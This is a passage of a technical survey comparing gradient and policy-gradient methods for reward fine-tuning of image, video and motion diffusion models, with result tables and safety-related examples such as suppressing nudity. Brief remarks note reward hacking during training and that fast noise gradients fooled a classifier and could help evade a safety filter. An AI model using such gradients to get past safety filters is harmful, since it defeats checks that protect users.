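Truncation therefore does little harm when a change in the weights affects early and late steps in the same way, but it fails when the effects oppose each other, as in the two-step example. Truncation suits style, since a preference for vivid color or fine texture applies at most stages of generation. The outcome is harder to predict for nudity, because the last steps can blur skin or cover it with clothing, but the early steps determine whether the picture contains a person and in what pose.

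Training only the last step can still change what a picture shows. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT-LV to train a model on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. Given the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the original model produced a faithful picture less than half the time, and the fine-tuned model almost always did. The training also had unwanted effects, such as adding rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

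Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a related test on AlignProp. They turned off the trained adapter for ten steps at a time and compared the pictures. The early steps mostly affected semantic content, and the late steps affected fine detail. Like the earlier test, this indicates that the adapter matters early in the chain. It does not show that the gradient has to reach the early steps, because AlignProp's adapter had received some gradient from them during training. Both groups judged the effect by looking at sample pictures rather than measuring it over many prompts.

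### Results that favor a longer backward pass

Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained on HPSv2 and got a different ranking. Their base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, started at 2.74 on a scale ten times that of the previous table. After 100 epochs, $K=1$ had reached 2.91, $K=10$ 3.14 and random $K$ 3.30. In a survey with 500 responses per question, people preferred AlignProp's pictures to ReFL's 71% of the time for quality and 65% of the time for matching the prompt. Since ReFL also skips the end of the sampling process during training, the survey does not isolate the effect of the longer backward pass.

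Ren and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score, much as Clark and colleagues had done, and found that truncated backpropagation made the reward drop sharply during training. The fewer steps they differentiated, the worse the drop. They report that in the most severe cases the model generates pure noise.

Their alternative, the recursive likelihood ratio estimator, keeps the exact gradient for the last step and estimates the contributions of the other steps from random perturbations. In simplified form:

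$$\hat g = \nabla r(x_0)\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial\theta} \;+\; r(x_0)\,\frac{z_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j^2}\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial\theta} \;+\; r(x_0)\sum_{i\in C}\frac{\xi_i^{\top}}{s^2}$$

- The opening term differentiates the reward and the last step exactly, like DRaFT-K with $K=1$.
- The middle term covers a short block of steps at a random place in the chain. Here $m_j$ is the latent that the block would produce without the noise $z_j$, which has variance $\sigma_j^2$ and enters at the block's final step. If the picture earns a high reward, the update makes the block more likely to move the latent in the direction of that noise. Backpropagation runs only inside the block.
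- The sum covers the remaining steps, $C$. At each of them the software adds noise $\xi_i$, with standard deviation $s$, to the weights themselves and weights that perturbation by the reward. This needs no backpropagation.

Ren and colleagues prove that the combined estimator is correct on average. Its estimates vary more from sample to sample than a truncated gradient because two of its parts use only the value of the reward. They used blocks of two steps and weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the combined estimator reached an HPSv2 score of 29.22 (scores here are multiplied by 100), and AlignProp reached 27.02. Removing the weight-noise term lowered the combined estimator's score to 26.70, and removing the block term lowered it to 27.07. With only the last step's exact gradient, the score was 23.66.

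### Why the results conflict

The bias from the missing early-step term cannot explain the conflict by itself. It was present in all of these truncation experiments, including those of Clark and colleagues, where it did not ruin training.

Putting the HPSv2 results on one scale narrows the disagreement. The gains below are for $K=1$ over each group's own starting model.

| Experiment | Start | After training with K = 1 | Gain |
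|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 0.270 | 0.347 | 0.077 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.017 |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.016 |

Last-step training raised the score in all three cases, including in the paper that reports collapse, but two of the groups got only about a fifth of the third's improvement. Clark and colleagues did better with $K=1$ than Prabhudesai and colleagues did with random $K$ (0.330), so something else in the setup mattered more than the choice of $K$. Ren and colleagues and Clark and colleagues used the same base model and prompts from the same dataset, but their scores before training are 0.049 apart, so they must have sampled or scored their pictures differently.

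Several differences in training could contribute:

- Learning rate. Clark and colleagues used 0.0002 for HPSv2 and lowered it during training. Ren and colleagues used 0.0005 and Prabhudesai and colleagues used 0.001. For the aesthetic score, however, Clark and colleagues used 0.0004, which is too close to 0.0005 to explain the collapse alone.
- Safeguards. Clark and colleagues clipped gradients in all their experiments and used weight decay, which pulls the adapter back toward zero. Ren and colleagues list neither among their settings. Yet the clipping limit hardly mattered at $K=1$, and Clark and colleagues call weight decay helpful but not critical.
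- Length of training. The 10,000 updates that Clark and colleagues used give a slow method time to catch up. This would help explain the small gains in the other two papers, but not the collapse, which came with more training.
- Tuning. Every group found that its own method worked best. Settings that suit random $K$ may suit $K=1$ badly, and the reverse.

Results with AlignProp suggest that the setup determines whether training collapses. Prabhudesai and colleagues introduced random truncation to prevent collapse and report that it did. When Ren and colleagues ran AlignProp, it kept pace with their own method at first and then collapsed severely. This pattern would fit a truncated gradient that points the right way early in training and the wrong way later, as in the row of agents that Tallec and Ollivier studied. It would fit updates that are too large equally well. An experiment that varied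 $K$, the learning rate and clipping together could separate these explanations, but none of the three papers includes one.

Reported results for ReFL conflict in a similar way. Xu and colleagues chose a random late step because training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues found that training on the last step alone slightly outperformed ReFL. One difference is that the ReFL algorithm updates the diffusion model's weights, whereas Clark and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter, which restricts how much the model can change.

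Truncating to a few steps can work very well, but success with one recipe does not guarantee success with another. A developer can test the gradient's direction with little compute by making a small update, regenerating the same pictures from the same starting noise, and checking whether their average score went up. For recurrent networks, *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* adjusts the truncation length during training to keep the estimated bias below a chosen limit. Testing the gradient's direction matters more for safety objectives because all of these comparisons of $K$ used aesthetic or preference scores, for which the gradients from early and late steps are likely to point in similar directions.

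### One to four steps in a video model

The more recent *Diffusion-DRF* fine-tunes the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B. Its reward comes from a frozen vision-language model's answers to questions about each video, such as whether the requested objects appear and whether the motion is physically plausible. Training uses 25 sampling steps. The overall score is the average of five categories on VBench-2.0, a separate benchmark.

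| Steps differentiated | Overall score | Common sense | Physics | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.99 | 55.52 | 48.40 | – |
| 1 | 53.16 | 52.93 | 54.99 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 57.24 | 56.18 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 58.11 | 56.09 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 56.96 | 56.85 | 75 GB |

Three runs with $K=4$ had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so the overall gain of 0.17 points from one step is indistinguishable from chance. With one step, physics rose by 6.6 points, but the other four categories all fell, common sense by 2.6. Going from one step to two added 1.20 points overall, far more than random variation would explain. Going from three to four added only 0.33, which could be chance.

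This result can be reconciled with the image experiments. Clark and colleagues also found that five steps worked better than one, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that ten worked better than one. The image results disagree mainly about longer backward passes, which *Diffusion-DRF* did not test.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of how far back a gradient reaches. The video model's schedule has a "shift" of 5, which places most steps at high noise levels. When a fraction $u$ of the schedule remains, the share of noise in the video is

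$$\sigma = \frac{5u}{1+4u}$$

With four of 25 steps left, $u = 0.16$ and $\sigma$ is about 0.49, so those four steps take the video from roughly half noise to none. The last step alone starts at a $\sigma$ of about 0.17. A developer transferring a truncation length between models should therefore match the noise level where the differentiated steps begin instead of the number of steps.

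## Reaching the early steps without the full chain

Truncation keeps the gradient manageable by leaving out the early steps. Since 2024, several groups have looked for ways to train those steps too without differentiating the full chain. Their methods record little or nothing for differentiation while generating the picture, so generation needs hardly more memory than in ordinary use. They then build a path from the reward back to the weights that passes through only a few network calls, which can come from any part of the chain.

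### The sum of direct effects

The simplest of these paths uses a cut from the opening section, the stop-gradient on the network's input at every step. In a flow model, one step becomes

$$x_{t-1} = x_t - h_t\,v_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t), t)$$

Adding up all the steps gives the finished picture:

$$x_0 = x_T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\,v_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t), t)$$

Every network input in this sum counts as a constant, so the weights affect the picture only through the network's output at each step. The derivative is therefore a plain sum with no Jacobian products:

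$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) \approx -\nabla r(x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t, t)}{\partial \theta}$$

In a diffusion model, each term also has a scale factor that the noise schedule fixes in advance. Because no term depends on another, the software can compute $\nabla r(x_0)$ once and then revisit the stored steps one at a time, in any order.

The sum leaves out how a change in one step affects later steps. Suppose an update shifts the first step of the beach picture toward a more distant figure. The next 49 network calls would receive different inputs and might draw different clothing, or none, but the sum is computed as if the shift passed unchanged into the finished picture. Multiplying out the exact gradient for 50 steps gives about $10^{15}$ separate products, and the sum keeps 50 of them. That count does not measure how large the missing products are.

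*You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li et al., 2025) derives the same sum from parallel sampling. A parallel sampler guesses all the intermediate states at once and corrects them in rounds until they stop changing, at which point they match the states the ordinary sampler would have produced. If $F$ is one round of corrections, the exact derivative contains the inverse matrix $(I - \partial F/\partial x)^{-1}$. Replacing this inverse with the identity matrix leaves the sum of direct effects.

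They also prove a limit on the error:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\lambda\,\rho\,L}{1-\lambda}$$

Here $\rho$ bounds the reward's gradient, $L$ bounds the effect of the weights on one round, and $\lambda$, which must be below 1, is the factor by which a round shrinks differences between guesses. Dou and colleagues argue that $\lambda$ is small because parallel sampling converges in a few rounds, but their own measurements cast doubt on this. If $\lambda$ were small, the exact gradient and the approximation would be close, but the exact gradient grew sharply as they differentiated through more steps, while the approximation stayed about the same size. The approximation may be useful because it is steadier than the exact gradient, even where it is inaccurate.

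This method records one randomly chosen step in each update. Over many updates, this averages out to the full sum, up to a constant factor. In experiments training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score and on HPSv2, the reward rose faster than with randomly truncated AlignProp, and training took about half the time. Training on the last step alone became unstable at the same learning rate. The method did not prevent reward hacking, and the pictures lost variety when training pushed the aesthetic score too far.

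The same approach gives a faster gradient for the starting noise, which otherwise requires the full chain. The software records only the first step and treats later network outputs as constants. For a latent diffusion model, this took 1.9 seconds per gradient, compared with 17 and 27 seconds for two full-chain methods. Dou and colleagues used it to find small changes to the noise that made an image classifier mislabel the finished picture. They succeeded in 96% of cases, while the full-chain methods succeeded in about 52%. Faster gradients can therefore also help someone trying to evade a safety filter.

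### Training a few spaced steps

Wu and colleagues based a method called DRTune on the sum of direct effects. Each update selects a few equally spaced steps, starting from a random position, and treats the network's output at all other steps as a constant. Like ReFL, DRTune stops sampling at a random late step and scores a one-step estimate of the finished picture. They found that training about a tenth of the steps worked well, or five in a chain of 50.

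An experiment with the stop-gradient indicates that the Jacobians made the full chain hard to train. When Wu and colleagues trained all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, training failed without the stop-gradient and worked with it. Adding the stop-gradient to AlignProp roughly halved the number of iterations needed to reach a similar reward.

They then compared DRTune with late-step methods and AlignProp, giving each method two hours on four A100 GPUs. The early steps made a large difference to left-right symmetry, which depends on the layout of the whole picture. DRTune reduced the symmetry error to 0.055, while every other method stayed above 0.72. The early steps made almost no difference to general preference as measured by PickScore, where DRTune scored 0.2492 and the best version of ReFL scored 0.2491.

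A later comparison qualifies the symmetry result. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ShortFT*, trained for six hours on two A800 GPUs and used different preference models to keep the pictures faithful to their prompts. The original model had a symmetry error of 0.853. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, reduced it to 0.418, and DRTune reduced it to 0.207. Last-step training can therefore change layout, but it was less effective than DRTune in this comparison.

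Wu and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a safety objective. They prompted the model for a subject "and books" and trained it to lower an object detector's highest score for a book.

| Method | Detector's score for books |
|---|---|
| DRTune | 0.0001 |
| ReFL, two versions | 0.0021 and 0.0029 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.0050 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.1024 |
| AlignProp | 0.9266 |

ReFL and DRaFT-10 nearly eliminated book detections without training the early steps, so training those steps was not necessary here. All the scores come from the detector used in training, so a second detector or a human viewer might still find books in the pictures.

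### Two leaps pinned to real states

DRTune discards every reaction of a later step to an earlier one. LeapAlign, the method of Liang and colleagues, restores one such reaction at a time. With $\sigma_t$ as the noise level at step $t$, an update works as follows:

1. The sampler generates a picture in 25 steps and stores the intermediate states.
2. The software picks two of the steps at random, an earlier one $k$ and a later one $j$.
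3. One network call leaps from the stored state $x_k$ to a prediction of the later state, $\hat x_j = x_k - (\sigma_k - \sigma_j)\,v_\theta(x_k)$.
4. A connector, $\hat x_j + \mathrm{sg}(x_j - \hat x_j)$, has the value of the real state $x_j$ but the derivative of the prediction.
5. Another call leaps from $x_j$ to a prediction of the finished picture, $\hat x_0 = x_j - \sigma_j\,v_\theta(x_j)$. A second connector replaces its value with the real $x_0$, which the reward model scores.

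The gradient then has three parts:

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} = -(\sigma_k-\sigma_j)\,G_k - \sigma_j\,G_j + \alpha\,\sigma_j(\sigma_k-\sigma_j)\,D_j\,G_k$$

Here $G_t$ is the derivative of the network's output at step $t$ with respect to the weights, and $D_j$ is the derivative of its output at step $j$ with respect to its input. The last part is the nested gradient from the opening section. It contains only one Jacobian, $D_j$, however long the original chain was. Liang and colleagues multiply it by $\alpha = 0.3$. In that section's two-step example, at $\theta = 3$, this gives a derivative of −0.025, compared with −0.25 for the sum of direct effects and an exact value of +0.50. Keeping 30% of the nested gradient therefore removes only 30% of the error in this example. The sign is still wrong, and correcting it would require an $\alpha$ above one third.

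The nested gradient contributed little when Liang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1. Removing it lowered LeapAlign's score from 0.4092 to 0.4064, still well above DRTune's 0.3882, so most of LeapAlign's advantage over DRTune must come from other parts of the design. For example, LeapAlign scores the real finished picture and gives less weight to updates whose leaps land far from the real states. It also stops optimizing a picture once its reward passes a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the scores from every evaluator the paper lists, including the one used for training.

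Their most direct test of the early steps changed only where the method could place the leaps. Placing them anywhere in the chain gave better results than placing them only in the less noisy half, as measured by GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers, colors and positions. This supports training the early steps, at least for prompts that specify a composition.

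### Four choices behind the gradient

Wang and colleagues put these methods into one framework, FlowBP, which describes each method by four choices:

- Reward input. The reward model can score the finished picture or an estimate of it.
- Active steps. These are the steps whose network calls the software reruns with gradients on. It treats all other network outputs as constants.
- Weights. Each active step can count according to its own size or to the length of the stretch it represents.
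- Coupling. The method can split the chain at a step $j$ and let some gradient cross from the later segment into the earlier one.

The resulting gradient is

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} = -\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}} w_i\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta} + \alpha\,w_j\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_j)}{\partial x_j}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{pre}}} w_i\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

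Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of active steps, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{pre}}$ contains those before the split, and $w_i$ are the weights. The first sum contains the direct effects, and the rest is the coupling. If every step is active, the weights are the step sizes, and there is no coupling, the formula reduces to the sum of direct effects.

| Method | Reward input | Active steps | Weights | Coupling |
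|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One-step estimate | One late step | Noise level at that step | None |
| DRaFT-LV | Estimate from the last step | The last step | Noise level at that step | None |
| DRTune | One-step estimate | A few spaced steps and the stopping step | Step sizes, and the noise level at the stopping step | None |
| LeapAlign | Finished picture | Two | Leap lengths | Scaled by α |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished picture | A few random steps | Step sizes | None |
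| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished picture | A few random steps on both sides of the split | Step sizes | Scaled by α |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Finished picture | Several, spread over two leaps | From a fitted curve | Scaled by α |

The last three methods are new. FlowBP-Sparse and FlowBP-Bridge rebuild the finished picture by replaying every sampling step. They rerun the network at the active steps and reuse the stored velocities elsewhere, so the result matches the real picture without a connector. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps but makes each more accurate by fitting a polynomial to the velocities at several points and integrating it, much as Simpson's rule estimates the area under a curve.

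### Results on three current models

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues compared all seven methods on SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base, using their own implementations of the earlier methods. Each model trained on HPSv2.1 for 250 or 300 updates and then generated pictures for 400 new prompts. The table shows the training reward and UnifiedReward-Alignment, a separate model's rating of how well each picture matches its prompt.

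| Method | HPSv2.1: SD3.5-M | HPSv2.1: FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1: FLUX.2 | Alignment: SD3.5-M | Alignment: FLUX.1-dev | Alignment: FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.287 | 3.39 | 3.32 | 3.64 |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 0.393 | 0.427 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.68 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 | 0.390 | 0.423 | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.65 |
| DRTune | 0.387 | 0.392 | 0.412 | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.425 | 3.49 | 3.53 | 3.69 |
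| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.438 | 3.48 | 3.54 | 3.67 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.439 | 3.47 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 | 0.413 | 0.432 | 3.51 | 3.58 | 3.67 |

The new methods raised the training reward most on all three models. Their lead was less consistent on prompt matching, where LeapAlign came first on FLUX.2 and DRaFT-LV almost tied for first on SD3.5-M. On three other scores (PickScore, ImageReward and a rating of image quality), one of the new methods came first on every model.

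GenEval should show the benefit of early steps more clearly because it tests composition. Wang and colleagues ran it on FLUX.1-dev:

| Method | Overall | Spatial position | Attributes on the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.25 | 17.75 | 40.25 |
| ReFL | 65.94 | 22.25 | 47.75 |
| DRaFT-LV | 68.31 | 23.25 | 50.00 |
| DRTune | 66.78 | 20.75 | 51.50 |
| LeapAlign | 67.44 | 22.25 | 49.50 |
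| FlowBP-Sparse | 68.19 | 22.00 | 52.25 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 68.75 | 27.25 | 55.50 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 69.88 | 23.75 | 60.00 |

DRaFT-LV differentiates only the last step, yet it beat DRTune, LeapAlign and FlowBP-Sparse on the overall GenEval score and achieved 76% of the best method's improvement. It trailed FlowBP-Lagrange by 1.6 points, but that gap could be partly chance. GenEval checks about 2,200 images, so each overall score has a sampling error of nearly one point, and Wang and colleagues list only one random seed for training. FlowBP-Lagrange's ten-point lead on attributes is harder to explain by chance.

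The gap is small partly because last-step training also changes the early steps, which share the same weights. Also, a method that can reach the early steps may seldom train them. FlowBP-Sparse chooses its active steps at random but strongly favors late ones. On FLUX.1-dev, its sampling formula takes only 1 or 2% of them from the ten earliest of 25 steps. FlowBP-Lagrange, which had the best overall score, starts its earlier leap about a quarter of the way through the chain on average.

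The training prompts matter too. Liang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 50,000 GenEval-style prompts, again using HPSv2.1 as the reward. LeapAlign raised the position score from 19.50 to 30.25, while DRaFT-LV raised it to 24.00. These scores are not comparable with the ones in the table because the training prompts cover the same tasks as the benchmark, but they suggest that reaching the early steps helps more when the training prompts specify a layout.

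A simpler change also explains part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues modified ReFL to score the finished picture instead of a one-step estimate of it, leaving the active step and its weight unchanged. All five scores on FLUX.1-dev rose. PickScore reached 23.81, slightly above all three FlowBP methods, even though ReFL still trained only one late step.

All these scores measure preference, image quality or prompt matching, not safety. A safety objective could rank the methods differently. Matching the prompt more closely is undesirable when the prompt asks for prohibited content.

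### When a leap misses the finished picture

LeapAlign's connector makes the reward model score the real picture $x_0$, but the gradient passes through the prediction $\hat x_0$. The update therefore combines the reward's slope at $x_0$ with the way the weights change $\hat x_0$. This mismatch hardly matters when the two pictures are close. But a long leap along a curved path can put $\hat x_0$ far from $x_0$, and the reward's slope at $x_0$ may then be a poor guide to how $\hat x_0$ should change.

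Wang and colleagues tracked the distance between $x_0$ and $\hat x_0$ while training with LeapAlign. During one stretch, the distance spiked and the reward collapsed. FlowBP-Lagrange kept the distance smaller, which they say makes such a collapse less likely.

It is plausible that the error caused the collapse, but the timing alone does not prove it. A model damaged by an oversized update might also follow more sharply curved paths, which would increase the distance. LeapAlign already gives badly matched leaps less weight, which should limit the harm from any one of them. A clearer test would vary the length of the leaps while holding the learning rate and starting model fixed. Monitoring the distance takes almost no extra computation, and a developer could skip any update in which it is unusually large.

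### Shorter and substitute chains

Guo and colleagues' method, ShortFT, shortens the chain itself. It uses Hyper-SD, a four-step model distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5 that approximately follows the original model's trajectory. During training, Hyper-SD covers long stretches of the chain, while the original model, with trainable adapters, handles selected steps between them. The reward's gradient can reach the early steps from the finished picture through only a few network calls.

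Hyper-SD does not reproduce the original steps exactly, especially in fine detail, so adapters trained on the short chain may not work well on the long one. Guo and colleagues therefore train in four stages. The first stage uses shortcuts for most of the chain, and each later stage replaces one more shortcut with the original steps. By the end, training uses the same chain that will generate pictures for users.

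With equal computing budgets, ShortFT raised the HPSv2 score from 26.91 to 33.88, compared with 33.13 for DRaFT-LV and 32.79 for DRTune. Its advantage was larger on symmetry, where it reduced the error to 0.138, compared with DRTune's 0.207. Some of that advantage came from using separate adapters for different parts of the chain, since the error was 0.187 with shared adapters. In a longer experiment, training the original model through shortcuts provided by the faster Hyper-SD gave a score of 35.97, while training Hyper-SD directly gave 32.92.

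Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, do without a chain of differentiated steps. Their method, SRPO, takes a generated picture $x_0$ and mixes in a known noise sample $\epsilon$ to get $x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$. The network estimates only a small share $\Delta$ of the noise to remove, and the software subtracts the rest exactly. In simplified form:

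$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_\sigma - \Delta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_\sigma) - (\sigma-\Delta)\,\epsilon}{1-\sigma}$$

An ordinary one-step estimate corresponds to $\Delta = \sigma$. At a noise level of 0.8, setting $\Delta$ to 0.04 reduces the effect of the network's error by a factor of 20. The reward model therefore receives a nearly clean picture even at high noise levels, and the gradient passes through only one network call. SRPO also scores each picture under two versions of the prompt, one with a desirable term added and one with an undesirable term, and trains on the difference, which reduces the influence of biases that affect both scores. The paper reports a more than threefold improvement in human-rated realism and aesthetic quality on FLUX.

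DRTune leaves part of the input to each step connected. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which works on models that generate human movement, applies the stop-gradient to the whole input. No gradient can then travel from the finished movement to an earlier step, so every step needs its own reward. Depending on the sampler, that reward comes from a one-step estimate of the finished movement or from a reward model that can score noisy movements.

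EasyTune addresses the opposite of the problem in Stable Diffusion. In its motion model, the Jacobians shrank toward zero during training, so the early steps received almost no signal through the chain. The table compares EasyTune with three other methods on a standard motion dataset. FID measures how far the generated movements differ from real ones as a group, and lower is better.

| Method | FID | Peak memory |
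|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.473 | 15.2 GB |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.197 | 37.3 GB |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.195 | 26.6 GB |
| DRTune | 0.313 | 27.0 GB |
| EasyTune | 0.132 | 22.1 GB |

EasyTune also reached the same reward as DRaFT 7.3 times faster. But it depends on scoring unfinished outputs. Tan and colleagues argue that noisy movements are simple enough to score, whereas noisy images are much harder. For the beach prompt, a nudity classifier would have to score estimates from the early steps, when the figure may still be a blur. Training the classifier on noisy images could help, but the classifier still could not detect details that the sampler has not yet determined.

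## Training from scored samples and per-step targets

Every method so far needs the derivative of the reward, which a moderator's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" does not provide. Policy gradients and reward-weighted training need only the scores. Adjoint Matching needs the derivative, but turns it into a separate regression target for each step.

### The policy gradient for a denoising chain

Two papers applied policy gradients to Stable Diffusion. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same update and added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Both methods treat generation as a series of decisions. The state is the current noisy image and the prompt, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the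 reward arrives after the last action. Policy-gradient training of language models uses the same estimator, with tokens as the actions.

The derivation starts from the probability of a whole chain, which is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_T) = \log p(x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$$

The weights do not affect the starting noise, so the first term drops out of the derivative. For any probability, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. Applying this identity to the average reward gives the formula from the opening section, in which the final reward multiplies the sum of the steps' log-probability gradients.

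In a standard random sampler, each step adds fresh noise $\epsilon_t$ of size $c_t$ to a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ that the network computes. The log-probability gradient then has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \frac{1}{c_t}\,\epsilon_t^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t)}{\partial\theta}$$

Suppose one of the beach pictures comes out clothed while most of its batch comes out nude. At each step of the clothed picture's chain, random noise pushed the latent in some direction. The update moves the mean of each step in the direction of that push, and for the nude pictures it moves the mean of each step away from the direction their noise pushed.

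The formula treats each $x_t$ as a recorded constant, so the software can differentiate one step's network call at a time, without any Jacobians between steps. The estimate has a term for each of the 50 steps and is correct on average. It includes the indirect effects that the sum of direct effects leaves out, because the classifier scores the final picture, which reflects how the earlier steps changed the later ones.

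The disadvantage of the policy gradient is its high variance. Suppose a latent consists of 16,384 numbers, each with its own adjustable mean and unit noise, and the reward is their sum. Raising one mean by 1 raises the reward by 1, so the pathwise derivative is exactly 1 for every sample. The policy gradient instead multiplies the noise in that one number by the whole reward, which also contains the noise in the other 16,383. Even with the average reward subtracted, the estimate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 128. Averaging over about 16,000 pictures would reduce the error to the size of the derivative itself. The weights of a real model move many of the numbers together, which makes the problem milder.

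Because generating each batch of pictures takes a lot of compute, Black and colleagues also tested a version that uses each batch for several updates. It multiplies each step's term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and clipping limits how much that ratio can affect an update. This version slightly outperformed the one that uses each batch once.

### What the first policy gradients could train

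Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on rewards that are hard to express in a prompt, such as JPEG file size. Rewarding small files made the model remove backgrounds and smooth what was left. Another reward used a text-comparison score to measure how well a vision-language model's description of each picture matched the prompt.

One of the prompts in that experiment was "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never drew correctly. Training on this prompt alone would probably not have helped, because there were no successes to reinforce. The model could improve on it only because training on other prompts changed the same weights. Likewise, if every picture generated for a prompt contains nudity, a yes-or-no safety reward gives no information about how to produce one without it.

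The improvement carried over to animals and activities outside the training prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, though cartoon style was not part of the reward.

Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using the preference model ImageReward as the reward. In one case, this corrected a bias in the original model. The prompt "Four roses" had produced whiskey-related pictures because a whiskey brand has that name. After training, the model produced flowers, and the average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

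Policy gradients can also cover only part of the chain. For robot-control policies, *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) found that fine-tuning the last few denoising steps is often enough.

### Making a deterministic flow random

Policy gradients need randomness in the steps, but *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that the usual sampler of a flow model is random only in its starting noise.

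Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by replacing the sampler with a random one that produces the same distribution of pictures at every noise level. If $\sigma$ is the current share of noise, $h$ the step size and $\eta$ the strength of the fresh noise, one step becomes

$$x_{t-1} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma}\,\hat n\Big] + \eta\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat n = x_t + (1-\sigma)\,v_\theta$$

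Here $\hat n$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture. The extra term removes a little of this noise beyond what the ordinary step removes, which lowers the noise variance by about $\eta^2 h$. The fresh noise, with variance $\eta^2 h$, restores it. The picture is therefore as noisy as the next step requires, but some of the noise is new.

Liu and colleagues set $\eta = a\sqrt{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. Training was slow at $a = 0.1$, because the samples hardly differed, and faster at $a = 0.7$. Raising $a$ to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and higher values ruined the pictures, so every reward was zero.

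The other part of the method comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which developers first used for language models. It generates a group of pictures for each prompt and converts their rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four beach pictures have rewards of −0.9, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.2, their advantages are −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and +1.71. The group average replaces the separate value network that other policy-gradient methods train to predict rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences when a group's scores are nearly equal.

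Liu and colleagues also found that the training pictures do not need to be high quality. They sampled in 10 steps during training instead of the 40 they used afterwards, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

The share of GenEval prompts that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) drew correctly rose from 63% to 95% after training. The reward came from the benchmark's own checker, which uses an object detector and fixed rules for counts, colors and positions, and the training prompts came from the benchmark's own templates. Accuracy also rose on harder tests. It went from 64% to 90% on 20 kinds of object that training had left out, and from 13% to 48% when a model trained to draw two to four objects was asked for five or six.

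Later methods change where the randomness enters. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which trains a speech generator, adds noise only within a window of early steps and updates the model only on those steps. The idea comes from the image methods MixGRPO and Flow-GRPO-Fast. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler and skips the conversion. It starts from the observation that the random methods can be understood as contrastive learning based on distances between samples.

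### Keeping the model close to the original

A policy gradient on its own has no reason to preserve anything that the reward does not measure. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A developer would like to penalize the change in the distribution of finished pictures, but nobody can compute that directly for a diffusion model. Fan and colleagues prove that the sum of the changes at the individual steps is an upper bound on it. When both models use the same amount of fresh noise, the penalty for one step is

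$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t) - \mu_{\text{base}}(x_t)\rVert^2}{2c_t^2}$$

To save computation, they omit the part of the penalty's gradient that accounts for how the weights change the states where the penalty is evaluated.

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on three rewards, with and without this penalty. The last two columns are scores on a separate set of prompts. DeQA is a model that rates image quality.

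| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
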